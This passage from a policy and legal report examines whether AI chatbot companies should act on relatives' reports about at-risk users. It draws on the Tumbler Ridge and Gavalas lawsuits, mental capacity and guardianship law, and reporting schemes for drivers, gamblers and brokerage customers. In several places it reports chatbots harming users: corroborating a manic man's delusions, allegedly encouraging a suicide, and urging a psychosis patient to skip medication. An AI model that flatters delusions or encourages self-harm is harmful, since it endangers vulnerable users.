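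The last of these objections is that a duty based on knowledge rewards ignorance. A company that stops monitoring its users has fewer flagged cases to answer for. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, and a letter sent to the company would make ignorance harder to claim. But the company could avoid such letters by providing no way to send them. The actual-belief test in *Ewing* would make this worse, since staff cannot believe a report they never read. A duty that covered what the company should have known would discourage this, but it would also invite the judgment by hindsight that Mosk feared. A narrower alternative would be to require large providers to accept reports of serious threats and read them promptly, and then judge them on what they did with the information.

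Even a perfect report would not establish a special relationship. The Berkeley police in *Tarasoff* had a good report but owed no duty because they had no such relationship. OpenAI can argue that it resembles the police, because it does not treat its users and cannot commit them to hospital. Plaintiffs can reply that a company is much closer to the therapist when its chatbot talks with someone every night for months and it controls the account. They may not need to win that argument if the chatbot made the user more dangerous. *Tarasoff* distinguished failing to control another person from endangering people through one's own conduct, which ordinary negligence law already covers.

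### Transparency as an alternative

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes making AI companies report users to the police. He warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low thresholds for reporting could expose innocent people to police investigations, and that the same reasoning would extend to emails, text messages and almost everything else people write. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If those standards were too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

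Transparency alone would probably not have changed the decision in June 2025, since OpenAI applied the standard it had, but it might have led people to criticise that standard before the shooting. Geist mainly objects to companies monitoring what users type, and that objection is much weaker against a rule about reading letters from outsiders. His proposal would also help those outsiders if companies had to publish how they handle reports. A frightened sister, for example, could find out whether her evidence met the threshold.

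### The law in late 2026

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may give courts their clearest chance to decide whether the duty extends to AI companies. Families sued in April, and *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits in September. British Columbia sued later that month, alleging that OpenAI's leadership had rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

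Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI first argued the cases belonged in British Columbia, because they concerned local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. In a motion that became public on 7 December, OpenAI also denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may help OpenAI show that its chatbot did not encourage her, but they are less helpful on the duty to warn, because the refusals were also signs that something was wrong.

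OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Gavalas v. Google concerns a danger to the user himself. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son into a romantic relationship and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. He says Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it, even after his son uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. Lior thinks these facts could support a duty to protect, and suggests that adults might name an emergency contact. As Lior describes it, the complaint cites only warning signs in the account and does not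 allege that Google ignored a report from the family.

If a court does recognise a duty, AI companies could face a broader one than therapists do in California. The state's statute limits the duty and gives immunity for warning, but it protects only psychotherapists, so a company would not automatically get either protection. A court might apply the original *Tarasoff* standard, which includes liability for dangers the company should have known about.

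Legislation has mostly not addressed how AI companies should handle reports from relatives and clinicians. The state duties that Lior counted apply to therapists and do not require an AI company to notify anyone. California's reporting rule for companion chatbots will give a state office yearly totals, which do not identify particular users. In Canada, the justice minister threatened regulation soon after the shooting if OpenAI did not change, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Such rules would cover what a company does when it becomes suspicious itself, but not what it does when a parent reports a suspicion.

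Of these lawsuits and proposals, only Doe v. OpenAI turns on a report that an outsider actually sent.

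## Mental capacity, guardians and chosen delegates

Being Daniel's sister gives Ruth no legal power to decide anything for him. In England and the United States, parents lose their authority over a child when the child becomes an adult, usually at 18, and no other relative gains it. Most American states do let close relatives agree to medical treatment for a patient who cannot decide, but that power does not cover decisions about the patient's chatbot. For broader authority, Ruth would need a court order or an authorisation that Daniel gave while he was well.

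The provider does not need anyone else's authority to restrict an account under its own terms. Ruth's legal powers matter when she wants to act in Daniel's place, for example by closing his account, changing his settings or reading his chats.

### Relatives with a court order

Even a court order may give relatives less authority than they expect. *XY, Re* (2026) concerned a 29-year-old man with autism and several other conditions. Judge Hilder ruled on the case in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack capacity. In 2022 the court had made his parents and two brothers his welfare deputies, who could decide, among other things, whether he took part in "particular leisure or social activities".

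XY had posted racist comments online and given strangers his full name and address. Several professionals had found that he lacked capacity to decide about using the internet. According to his family, a mental health co-ordinator removed all restrictions on his devices in May 2024 without consulting anyone. His mother pressed for new restrictions, but the court did not approve a plan until November 2025.

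The deputies argued that their power over social activities covered the internet, and that they could decide anything about his welfare that the order did not exclude. Hilder rejected both arguments, because a welfare deputy has only the powers that the court expressly grants, and internet use is a separate subject from other leisure. She also refused to give them power over his internet use, because the family and the public bodies had by then agreed on a plan, and she thought an agreed plan was more likely to work.

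So the mother had good evidence, but even as a deputy she had no authority over XY's internet use. If the family had sent the order to an AI company and asked it to block XY's account, someone there would have had to read the list of powers to see that it did not include the internet.

Welfare deputies are rare. The judge in Lawson and Mottram thought that appointing one would usually not be in the person's best interests. *Personal welfare deputies, principle and pragmatism* (2026) reports that another judge has since taken a rather different approach. Families may therefore find the court more willing to appoint one than before.

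### The capacity test

Anyone deciding for Daniel must first establish that he cannot decide for himself. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, an adult has capacity unless someone shows otherwise. People must first take all practicable steps to help him decide, and they may not treat him as incapable just because his decision is unwise. He lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice.

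Daniel can probably explain what the hotel costs and repeat Ruth's objections to it, but it is doubtful whether he can weigh them. An assessor could ask what he would do if the hotel stood empty. Answering "I'd sell it at a loss" suggests that he can weigh them, even if the plan is terrible. Answering "It can't stand empty, because I know what guests want before they do" suggests that mania may be preventing him from considering the risk.

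The test of mental capacity applies to one decision at one time. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties who had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He believed that his brain had been perfected, and ChatGPT told him that he might be "a prototype for what's next". His partner and a friend took him to hospital, where he declined an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice. Clinicians decided that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and detained him. Weeks later, at the start of a voluntary stay in a private unit, he still had a raised mood and poor insight, but staff judged that he had capacity to refuse the antipsychotic, and stopped it.

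A provider is badly placed to apply this test. In a 2025 case that Karim and Hurst discuss in *Presumption of capacity*, the Court of Protection gave limited weight to expert evidence based only on documents, and reaffirmed that refusing an assessment does not show incapacity. A moderator with Ruth's letter and a month of chats would also have only documents to work from, and would lack the expert's knowledge.

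The test also excludes some people whom relatives worry about, because an impairment must be the cause of the person's inability to decide. In Re B, a 2019 case about a woman with a learning disability, a man kept messaging her, mostly on WhatsApp. The judge accepted that he influenced her, but held that her impairment, rather than his influence, explained why she could not make certain decisions. If a chatbot persuades a healthy person that they have disproved established physics, they may badly need help, but they do not lack capacity under the Act.

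### From internet use to chatbots

Mr Justice Cobb decided Re B together with Re A, which concerned a man who also had a learning disability. He held that deciding about internet and social media use is different from deciding about care or contact with other people. Mental Health Law Online's *Re A* (2019) reproduces his list of what a person must be able to understand, retain and weigh: what you share may reach strangers and you may be unable to stop it, though privacy settings can limit this; rude or offensive material may upset others; people you meet online may lie about who they are, and may exploit or harm you; and looking at or sharing extremely offensive material may be a crime.

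39 Essex Chambers' *Re A* (2019) reports that Cobb found that A lacked this capacity, but made only an interim finding about B so that she could first receive practical help to gain it. He approved an "internet access and safety" plan from the local authority rather than taking A offline, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Re A* (2019).

Much of the list is about dangerous people, so it fits chatbots poorly. Daniel should still understand that the company stores what he types, that staff may read some of it, and that he can change settings such as memory. Instead of the warnings about dishonest strangers, an assessor might check whether he understands that he is talking to a program, that it can sound certain when it is wrong, and that it tends to agree with him.

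Ruth's main worry is harder to fit into the list, because Cobb deliberately left psychological harm off it. He accepted that internet use can be addictive and can distort people's views, but noted that many people with capacity never think about this risk or do not care about it. It would be unfair to demand more insight from disabled people than from everyone else. By the same reasoning, a court might leave out the risk that a chatbot will reinforce a delusion.

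There is a reasonable argument for including it in Daniel's case. Under the Act, the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision are relevant information. Daniel's last episode ended in hospital and debt, so a chatbot's encouragement during another one has foreseeable consequences. Because this argument depends on his history, it would not justify testing every user on the psychology of flattery.

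Shah and Morrin report that their patient lacked capacity to make decisions about chatbot use specifically, but they do not explain how the team assessed this. His care plan read "no ChatGPT". They acknowledge that the restriction limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, and defend it as temporary, targeted and regularly reviewed. After he went home, his partner told the crisis team, "we do not want him on ChatGPT". The restriction stayed in the plan with his consent, and by then his partner's wishes alone would not have been enough to keep it there.

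If Daniel did lack capacity, whoever decided for him would have to act in his best interests, consider his past and present wishes, consult people who care for him where practicable, and look for a less restrictive option. A total ban may be unnecessary. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes an alternative used with a 19-year-old with psychosis, who spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah that encouraged him to skip his medication. He and his clinicians agreed to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit him to short, supervised tasks. His delusions weakened over about three months, though he had also moved to long-acting injections, which probably explain much of the improvement.

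### Guardianship in the United States

In most American states, a guardian makes personal decisions for an adult and a conservator manages the adult's property. California calls both conservators. The details vary, but the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a 2017 model law, is a useful guide to what reformers want.

Under the model law, anyone interested in Daniel's welfare, including Ruth or Daniel himself, may petition a court. The court sends a visitor to interview him and may order a professional evaluation. He can have a lawyer and contest the petition. Ruth must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care because he cannot evaluate information or make decisions, even with support. She must also show that nothing less restrictive would meet those needs. One alternative is supported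 decision-making, in which Daniel chooses people to help him understand his options but makes the decisions himself.

If the court appoints somebody, it should grant only the powers that Daniel's limitations require. A conservator might control the sale of his flat but not his current account or his chatbot. A court can also order a single protective step without appointing anyone. Judges have often granted full guardianships even where the law prefers limited ones, because a full order is simpler and avoids a return to court when a new problem comes up.

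An ordinary guardianship petition may take weeks, and by then Daniel may have recovered or already bought the hotel. Courts can appoint emergency guardians faster, usually for a limited period, but they need evidence of serious harm in the near future. Guardianship also carries a stigma that may outlast the illness, and it is too slow and too drastic for most manic episodes.

### Asking a company to suspend an account

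Most American states have adopted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law on how executors, conservators and others can deal with someone's online accounts. Section 14 seems well suited to this problem because it lets a conservator with general authority over a person's assets ask a company to suspend or terminate that person's account "for good cause". The Act does not define that phrase.

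Hawaii's version, *HRS 0556A 0014*, requires a conservator seeking data to send a written request, a certified copy of the court order that grants authority over the person's digital assets and, if the company asks, an account identifier or evidence linking the account to the person. To have an account suspended, the conservator must send a certified copy of the order giving authority over the person's property, as in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' text. The *Maine Revised Statutes* require only an ordinary copy.

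A guardian with no power over property generally cannot use this section. Utah is an exception because its version, which Justia reproduces, also covers guardians with general authority over assets. Elsewhere, a guardian who makes Daniel's health decisions might have no standing to request a suspension, while a conservator with general authority over his assets but no say in his health would be able to request one.

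The section probably covers chatbot accounts. A 2025 bill, the *Massachusetts Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, uses the uniform definition of an account, which is an arrangement under terms of service in which a company stores the user's digital assets "or provides goods or services to the user". A chatbot company stores conversations and provides a service. The case would be weaker for an account that Daniel's employer supplied for his work, because the uniform Act excludes an employer's digital assets.

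The power is less useful than it looks. According to PolicyRisk's *Custodian Compliance and Immunity*, which reproduces Guam's version, a company has 60 days to comply with a request to disclose data or terminate an account, and may tell the user about the request. The provision doesn't mention suspension, so read literally, it obliges a company to terminate an account but not to suspend one, even though suspension would better suit somebody who may recover within months. A court might interpret the provision to include suspension. The uniform text also lets a company refuse to terminate an account if it knows that someone has lawfully used it since the request arrived. That exception makes sense for a dead person's account, but it could also block a request to terminate Daniel's, because he is alive and logs in every night.

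A conservator's access to the chats may depend on whether they count as electronic communications. The Act protects the content of such communications more strongly than other stored data, which a conservator with authority over digital assets can usually obtain. But its drafters were thinking of messages between people, and the uniform definitions describe a list of "each person" with whom the user has communicated. If a court decided that talking to a program was not communication in this sense, a conservator could obtain Daniel's chats as easily as his other stored data. The Act lets users give directions that prevent such disclosure, so Daniel's instruction in the spring might protect him if he put it somewhere that the company would treat as a direction.

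### Abuse by guardians, and the case for abolition

A genuine court order does not prove that the person holding it is honest. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians over two decades. It examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also obtained guardian certification in four states using fictitious identities, one of which had a dead person's Social Security number. The office selected the 20 cases and could not determine how common abuse was, but the cases show that courts had missed serious problems.

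People under guardianship may object to a guardian's control over their communications. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, with her father in charge for most of that time, and told a judge in 2021 that it was abusive. A former employee of a security firm told the New York Times that the firm had monitored Spears's phone. Her father's lawyer said that her father had acted within the authority the court gave him. An AI provider that gave every conservator full transcripts could make such surveillance very easy. When a conservator requests transcripts, the provider should check what the court order covers and tell the user about the request unless doing so would create a serious danger.

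Some critics want to abolish all guardianship. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires countries to support them in using it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that countries must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. The committee said that if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, helpers should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, rather than their own view of the person's best interests.

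The usual reply is that some people need a substitute decision-maker. Someone in a coma cannot choose even with support, and a helper who interprets the wishes of someone with advanced dementia is in effect making the decision. Admitting this is safer because a court can then supervise the helper. This reply is convincing for people who cannot express any wish, but such people are a small minority of those under guardianship. It does not justify the full orders that courts have given to people who could have managed with help.

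Article 12 has had some influence even on courts it does not directly bind. In Re A, Cobb noted that the UK had ratified the convention without making it part of domestic law, and said he should interpret capacity law consistently with it. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

Daniel is a difficult case for both sides because he can say clearly what he wants, but he wanted different things in the spring and in October. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested distinguishing a person's will, meaning their settled values and commitments, from their preferences at a particular moment. When the two conflict, he would usually follow the will. This gives a reason to let Daniel's decisions in the spring limit his choices in October, but somebody has to know what he decided, which is much easier if he wrote it down.

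### The nominated person

English mental health law is moving in this direction. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, every detained patient has a "nearest relative". Officials normally identify this person from a statutory list that starts with a spouse, followed by children, parents and siblings. The nearest relative can object to some detentions and order the patient's discharge, although a clinician can block the discharge on grounds of danger. If Daniel had no partner, children or living parents, his nearest relative might be Ruth, whatever he thought of her, and he would have to ask a court to replace her. The lawyers Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson (2026) call the rules "woefully out-of-date".

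The Mental Health Act 2025 will replace the nearest relative with a nominated person. A patient can choose this person at any time while they have capacity to do so, according to Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*. Daniel could choose a friend who had never met his family. The nominated person will have similar powers to the nearest relative and a new right to be consulted on care plans and treatment decisions, as the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) explains.

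This change was not among the first parts of the Act to take effect. Ruck Keene (2026), in *MH Bill updated Keeling Schedule*, identifies the few sections that came into force on 18 February 2026, most of them about prisoners and offenders, and had no timetable for the rest. The law firm Hempsons, in *The Mental Health Act 2025*, expected most other changes to take about two years, and mentioned a suggestion that full implementation could take ten. Until this change takes effect, patients still have the relative that the list gives them.

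### Crisis plans and compulsory admission

The 2025 Act also promotes advance choice documents, in which people record their preferences about care while they have capacity. Clinicians will have to consider these documents, and health bodies will have to tell people at risk of detention about them and help those who want to write one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists notes that these duties fall short of the statutory right a parliamentary committee recommended. Many American states have laws on a similar document, the psychiatric advance directive, in which a patient can also name somebody to make treatment decisions.

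Researchers have tested whether such documents keep people out of compulsory care, with mixed results. In a trial in southern England (Claire Henderson and colleagues, 2004), 160 people with psychosis or bipolar disorder either received ordinary care or wrote a joint crisis plan with their clinical team. The plan recorded what a relapse looked like, what helped and whom to contact. Over 15 months, clinicians used compulsory powers on 13% of the people with plans and 27% of the others. But in a larger English trial of 569 people (Graham Thornicroft and colleagues, 2013), the figures were 18% and 20%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many clinicians in that trial had not taken the planning seriously. In a French trial of 394 people (Aurélie Tinland and colleagues, 2022), trained peer workers with their own experience of mental illness helped patients write directives. Over a year,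 27% of those offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others.

Together, the trials suggest that a plan can help if someone works on it with the patient and the professionals then use it. None of the trials involved AI companies, and a form that users fill in alone in a settings menu would resemble the weaker version of the intervention.

### A plan for the chatbot

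Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, call for "digital advance statements" that build a person's relapse prevention plan into the AI's behaviour. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), an article on an earlier version of the work, describes what a user might write, ideally with a clinician. The user could list themes from past delusions and early warning signs, and give the AI permission to intervene gently if these return. They could also write a message to themselves for the AI to show them when they seem to be losing touch with reality.

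In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) propose advance directives that chatbot users could opt into. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) more modestly suggests that chatbots help people in crisis recall a plan they already have, or offer to help them write one. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* says families should take part in safety planning around chatbots and learn the early warning signs.

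The permission Sapatkin describes takes effect when the AI recognises a relapse in the conversation. Daniel may show few signs of one, since he is typing about occupancy rates and not about lithium. A more useful statement would also name people whose reports the provider should accept. In the spring, Daniel might write: "If Ruth or my psychiatrist tells you I've stopped my medication, stop encouraging big purchases for two weeks and show me this note. Tell me who wrote to you. Don't tell either of them what I've said."

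Those few lines would make Ruth a chosen delegate and remove the ambiguity in "keep my family out", because they address separately whether she may report and whether she may read. They would also give the provider much better evidence of what Daniel wants than any theory about his deeper will. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already lets users name someone, but only to receive alerts.

Daniel may cancel the statement in October, when he most needs it. Under English law, a patient can withdraw an advance refusal of treatment only while they have capacity to do so. American states differ on whether a patient without capacity can revoke a directive. A provider can't easily copy the English rule, because it cannot assess Daniel's capacity, and he might have a good reason for cancelling, such as finding out that Ruth had been lying about him.

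One solution is to let him cancel most of the statement at once but keep the mildest part in force briefly, if he agreed to this in the spring. The provider would stop accepting new reports from Ruth immediately, while the chatbot could remain cautious about large purchases for three more days. He would lose very little if he was well, and if he was manic he might get some sleep before the caution ended. In Europe even this delay might be unlawful if it relied on health data, since he can withdraw his consent to the use of such data at any time.

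The provider should also help him write the statement. It could ask him to confirm it a week later, remind him of it every six months, and suggest that he review it with a clinician or a friend. It should tell Ruth that he has named her and let her decline. A controlling partner could pressure a user into naming them, so the user should be able to remove a delegate without the provider telling the delegate who did it.

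Many people will never write such a statement, including some who have never been ill. The man in Shah and Morrin's report, for example, had no psychiatric history, so he had no reason to plan for a relapse. A stalker would not name his victim as a delegate, so a provider that accepted reports only from chosen delegates would have had to ignore Jane Doe's.

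## Reports about drivers, gamblers, bank customers and social media users

Driving authorities, gambling regulators, financial firms and social media companies already accept reports about adults who have not appointed anyone to speak for them. Their records show who sends these reports, what happens to the people described in them and, in a few cases, whether anyone was safer afterwards.

### Unfit drivers in Missouri

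Since 1999 Missouri has had a formal process for relatives, police officers and health professionals to report a driver of any age as unfit. Under the law, as reproduced in Justia's *2022 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2022), a relative who reports must be an adult and either the driver's spouse or a fairly close blood relation, and cannot report the same person twice in twelve months. The sender must sign the report and describe what they personally observed or physical evidence. Senders who report honestly are immune from lawsuits, but deliberately filing a false report is a crime. The Missouri Department of Revenue, which issues licences, keeps the sender's identity confidential unless a court requires otherwise.

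In an appeal reproduced in Ott Law's *Betty McCracken v. Director of Revenue*, the court relied on an earlier ruling that the Department of Revenue has good cause to act if a police officer, physician or family member reports that a driver cannot drive safely.

The department then sends the driver a certified letter requiring a medical form or a test within 30 days. After seeing the results, it can leave the licence unchanged, restrict it, order a road test or revoke it. It can also revoke the licence of anyone who does not respond. The driver can appeal to a county court.

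Thomas Meuser and colleagues studied the files of 4,100 drivers aged 50 or over who were reported between 2001 and 2005 as possibly unfit to drive. *Medical Fitness to Drive and a Voluntary State Reporting Law* (2008), published by the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity, says that police officers sent 30% of the reports, licence office staff 27%, physicians 20% and family members 16%. The drivers were 80 on average, and 45% had some indication of dementia or cognitive impairment.

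Only 144 of them, or 3.5%, still had a valid licence at the end. By December 2006, 38% had died, but deaths do not explain the result, because only 2.4% of the survivors held a licence, compared with 67% of living drivers in a comparison group of the same age and sex.

Most of the drivers never took a road test, so this does not show that nearly all the reports were right. About half dropped out at the first step by not sending in the medical form. Of the 562 who took the test, most failed. Even among drivers whose physicians had rated them capable of driving safely, 7% kept their licences. The AAA Foundation report acknowledges that many people left the process too early for anyone to know whether they were unfit. Some may have been glad of a reason to stop driving, and others may have missed the deadline. The department gave another 30 days to anyone who asked, but it did not tell drivers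 that they could ask, and a person with dementia is unlikely to think of asking.

Results elsewhere were very different. The same report cites figures from the 1990s showing that Florida revoked the licences of 11.7% of reported drivers and Ontario 7%. In the Australian state of Victoria, about half of reported drivers failed a road test. These drivers were not all as old or as ill as those in Missouri, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that what happens to a reported person depends heavily on the procedure, not only on whether the report about them is true.

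Missouri's reports picked out dangerous drivers. In 2002, 9.3% of the living reported drivers had a crash, compared with 2.2% of the others. This gap is partly circular, since a crash often prompted the police to send a report. Comparing the senders is more useful. Of the drivers reported by police, 47% had crashed in the previous six months, compared with 19% of those reported by relatives and 19% of those reported by physicians. Relatives therefore seem to have raised concerns earlier than the police did, although some were still too late to prevent a crash.

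Relatives also sent the department few reports. If their share was the same among all reported drivers, they sent about 170 a year, in a state with over 600,000 drivers aged 65 or older. Meuser and colleagues found in their training sessions that most potential reporters had never heard of the law. This is some reassurance for an AI company worried about receiving too many letters, though a web form is easier to fill in than a signed paper one, and ChatGPT has far more users than Missouri has drivers.

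Of the 2,028 drivers with a medical evaluation, a third had been reported by a physician, and the department usually accepted that physician's report as the evaluation. This saved time, but it was a weakness of the system because one person could both raise the concern and supply most of the evidence for it. An AI company could easily do the same by accepting a psychiatrist's letter as both the report and the evaluation.

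### Doctors' warnings in Ontario

In Ontario, doctors warn patients whose health may make them unsafe drivers and report them to the province. The province then sends each patient a letter, and the patient knows who made the report. The province pays the doctor $36.25 per case and eventually suspends the licences of 10% to 30% of these patients, according to *Warnings to at-risk drivers reduce vehicle crashes* (Emery, 2012).

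Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (2012) followed 100,075 patients who received warnings about their fitness to drive from 6,098 doctors. In the three years before the warning, the patients made 4.76 emergency department visits per 1,000 people a year for crashes in which they were driving. In the year after it, the rate was 2.73, a fall of about 45%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning unfit drivers cuts crash-related ER visits, study finds* (2012).

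KALW (2012), a public radio station, pointed out that the researchers did not choose at random which patients to warn, so they could not prove that the warnings caused the fall. Some patients might have recovered or stopped driving anyway. But the patients' emergency visits after accidents in which they were not driving did not fall significantly, so a general improvement in their health is a less likely explanation. The warnings also rarely followed a serious crash. DynaMed's *Physicians' Warnings to Unfit Drivers May Reduce Emergency Department Visits for Accidents* notes that 98% of them came before any crash that sent the patient to an emergency department. The warnings probably prevented crashes, though nobody measured how much less the patients drove.

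The warnings may also have done harm. Emergency visits for depression rose from 19.15 to 23.91 per 1,000 people a year. For every 100,000 patients, there were about 200 fewer visits a year for crashes and 480 more for depression. These numbers suggest that a report can hurt the person it describes even when it is accurate and comes from a well-meaning doctor. They do not show that the warnings were a mistake, since a crash can kill somebody else, and some of the patients were probably becoming more ill for other reasons.

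In the following year, patients also made about 0.66 fewer visits each to the doctor who had warned them. According to Emery, they did not see doctors less often overall. They seem to have lost some trust in the person who reported them but not in medicine in general. An AI user can leave even more easily, because a new chatbot account takes a few minutes to set up.

A later study, *Physician Warnings in Psychiatry and the Risk of Road Trauma* (Lustig, Kurdyak and colleagues, 2016), followed people more like Daniel: 23,145 Ontario patients with schizophrenia, mood disorders, personality disorders or addictions. After a physician's warning, their crashes fell from 11.78 to 8.17 per 1,000 patients a year, but their psychiatric hospital admissions almost doubled, from 147 to 289.

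The warnings may not have caused all of those admissions. A doctor is most likely to warn a patient about driving when the patient is becoming manic or psychotic, which is also when the patient is most likely to need a hospital. The study compared the year after the warning with the previous four years, so it would have shown a rise even if the warnings had done no harm. But losing the use of a car can cut somebody off from work and friends, which could make a mental illness worse. The study cannot separate these explanations. An AI company that counted hospital admissions after reports about its users would have the same difficulty.

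Forcing doctors to report may also discourage them from diagnosing. A 2024 study of more than 223,000 American primary care clinicians found that those in states that require doctors to report dementia were more likely to underdiagnose it than those in other states. Wachtel's *Laws requiring doctors to report a dementia diagnosis to the DMV* gives the difference as 50%, while MDedge's *Mandatory DMV Reporting Tied to Dementia Underdiagnosis* gives it as 59%. The safety benefit is uncertain too. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of nearly 137,000 drivers hospitalized after crashes, in which dementia was no less common in states with physician-reporting laws. Both studies compare states that differ in many other ways, but they are good reasons not to make psychiatrists report their patients to AI companies. They are much less relevant to a voluntary letter from Ruth.

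### Gambling bans in Germany and Singapore

OASIS, Germany's national gambling ban register, lists people whom gambling operators must turn away. People can add themselves, or somebody else can apply for a third-party ban (*Fremdsperre*). The application can go to the regional authority in Darmstadt, which runs the register, or to any operator required to connect to it, according to the Präventionszentrum für Verhaltenssüchte Berlin's *Infoblatt Fremdsperre* (2025). Addiction counselling services can help with the form.

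The grounds for a ban are mostly financial. Rock (2025), in *Play by the rules*, quotes the 2012 version of the rules, which covered people who were at risk of gambling addiction, had too much debt, were not meeting their financial obligations, or were betting sums out of proportion to their income or wealth. The current rules, from 2021, are similar. The gambler can respond before a third-party ban begins, and the ban lasts at least a year. A wife can therefore support her request with bank statements and final demands, without having to show her husband's state of mind.

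Before 2021, a banned gambler who wanted to return had to be assessed for addiction. Gamblers no longer need this assessment and can have a ban lifted on request (Quack, 2024, *Selbstbestimmung vs. Suchtprävention*). So a relative can stop someone's gambling for a long time, but not permanently.

The register holds about 367,000 active bans and covers roughly 9,000 operators, who checked it more than 5.2 billion times in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *German gambling self-exclusion programme sees sharp rise in registrations*. The number of bans includes both those that gamblers requested for themselves and those that others requested, so it does not show how often families use the system.

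Singapore has a more formal procedure, in which a spouse, child, parent or sibling can apply for a Family Exclusion Order if someone's gambling has seriously harmed the family. In *Apply Family Exclusion Order*, the National Council on Problem Gambling suggests evidence such as bank statements, pawn tickets, loan sharks' notes and police reports of violence. The council contacts the applicant within three working days, and a committee usually holds a hearing two weeks after the application. The committee summons the gambler, who can agree to the order or object. If serious harm is imminent, the council can make a provisional order before the hearing.

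The council reveals the applicant's identity to the gambler. This is fair to him because he can then explain, for example, that his brother wants revenge over an inheritance, but it must deter some people who live with a violent gambler from applying. An order bars the gambler from casinos, from jackpot machine rooms in private clubs and from online betting with Singapore Pools, the legal betting operator. The applicant cannot choose only one of these. The council can also refer the gambler to counselling, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's *Strengthening Social Safeguards for Gambling*.

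There is little evidence on whether bans requested by relatives reduce gambling. The closest is a Swiss study, *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, which found that excluded gamblers were still gambling less often and spending less after 12 months. But it did not separate people who had asked to be excluded, and so already wanted to stop, from people whom others had excluded. Even people who ask for a ban often break it. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which about a third of them gambled at a venue they had asked to be excluded from.

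A ban also fails if it leaves an obvious alternative. Faisal Manap (2022), in *COS 2022*, told Singapore's parliament about a constituent whose wife had excluded herself and was also under a family order. She was still spending thousands of dollars at Singapore Pools, whose betting shops the orders did not cover. Answering an earlier question, the minister had said that excluding such people from the shops might drive them to illegal gambling, which is a reasonable worry.

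### Brokers and lenders

The trusted contact at an American brokerage firm works differently from OpenAI's, because the contact can give information as well as receive it. Rule 4512 of FINRA, the industry body that regulates these firms, requires a firm to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer. The customer can refuse and still open an account. The firm may get in touch with the contact about possible financial exploitation, and may also ask about the customer's health or whether the customer has a legal guardian. If Ruth were Daniel's contact at a brokerage, the firm could call her to ask about his health, and she could tell them if he was unwell.

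Naming a contact gives that person no power over the account. Only the firm can restrict the account, and FINRA's Rule 2165 lets it temporarily hold a payment or, since 2022, a securities trade. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. To place a hold, the firm must reasonably believe that somebody is exploiting the customer financially. A relative's phone call can contribute to that belief, but the firm has to review the facts itself.

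Within two business days, the firm must notify the people authorised to use the account and the trusted contact, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The hold can last 15 business days. The firm can extend it by 10 more if its review supports the original suspicion, and by another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. Holds are optional under the rule.

Daniel's hotel would probably not qualify for a hold. It may be a terrible investment, but nobody is stealing from him, and the rule only protects customers from exploitation. FINRA has consulted firms about how the rules work, but there appears to be no controlled study of whether holds save customers money or how often they delay a sensible payment.

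British lenders have a simpler protocol, called CARERS, for when a carer, such as a worried relative, rings about a customer. It is part of guidance that Chris Fitch and colleagues worked on with the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, for staff who deal with customers with mental health problems. Staff check whether the carer has authority to act for the customer. If not, they avoid discussing the account and explain why. They reassure the carer that they can still listen, but say they will need to share what they hear with the customer and with colleagues. They then record the carer's observations as unverified and summarise what might happen next.

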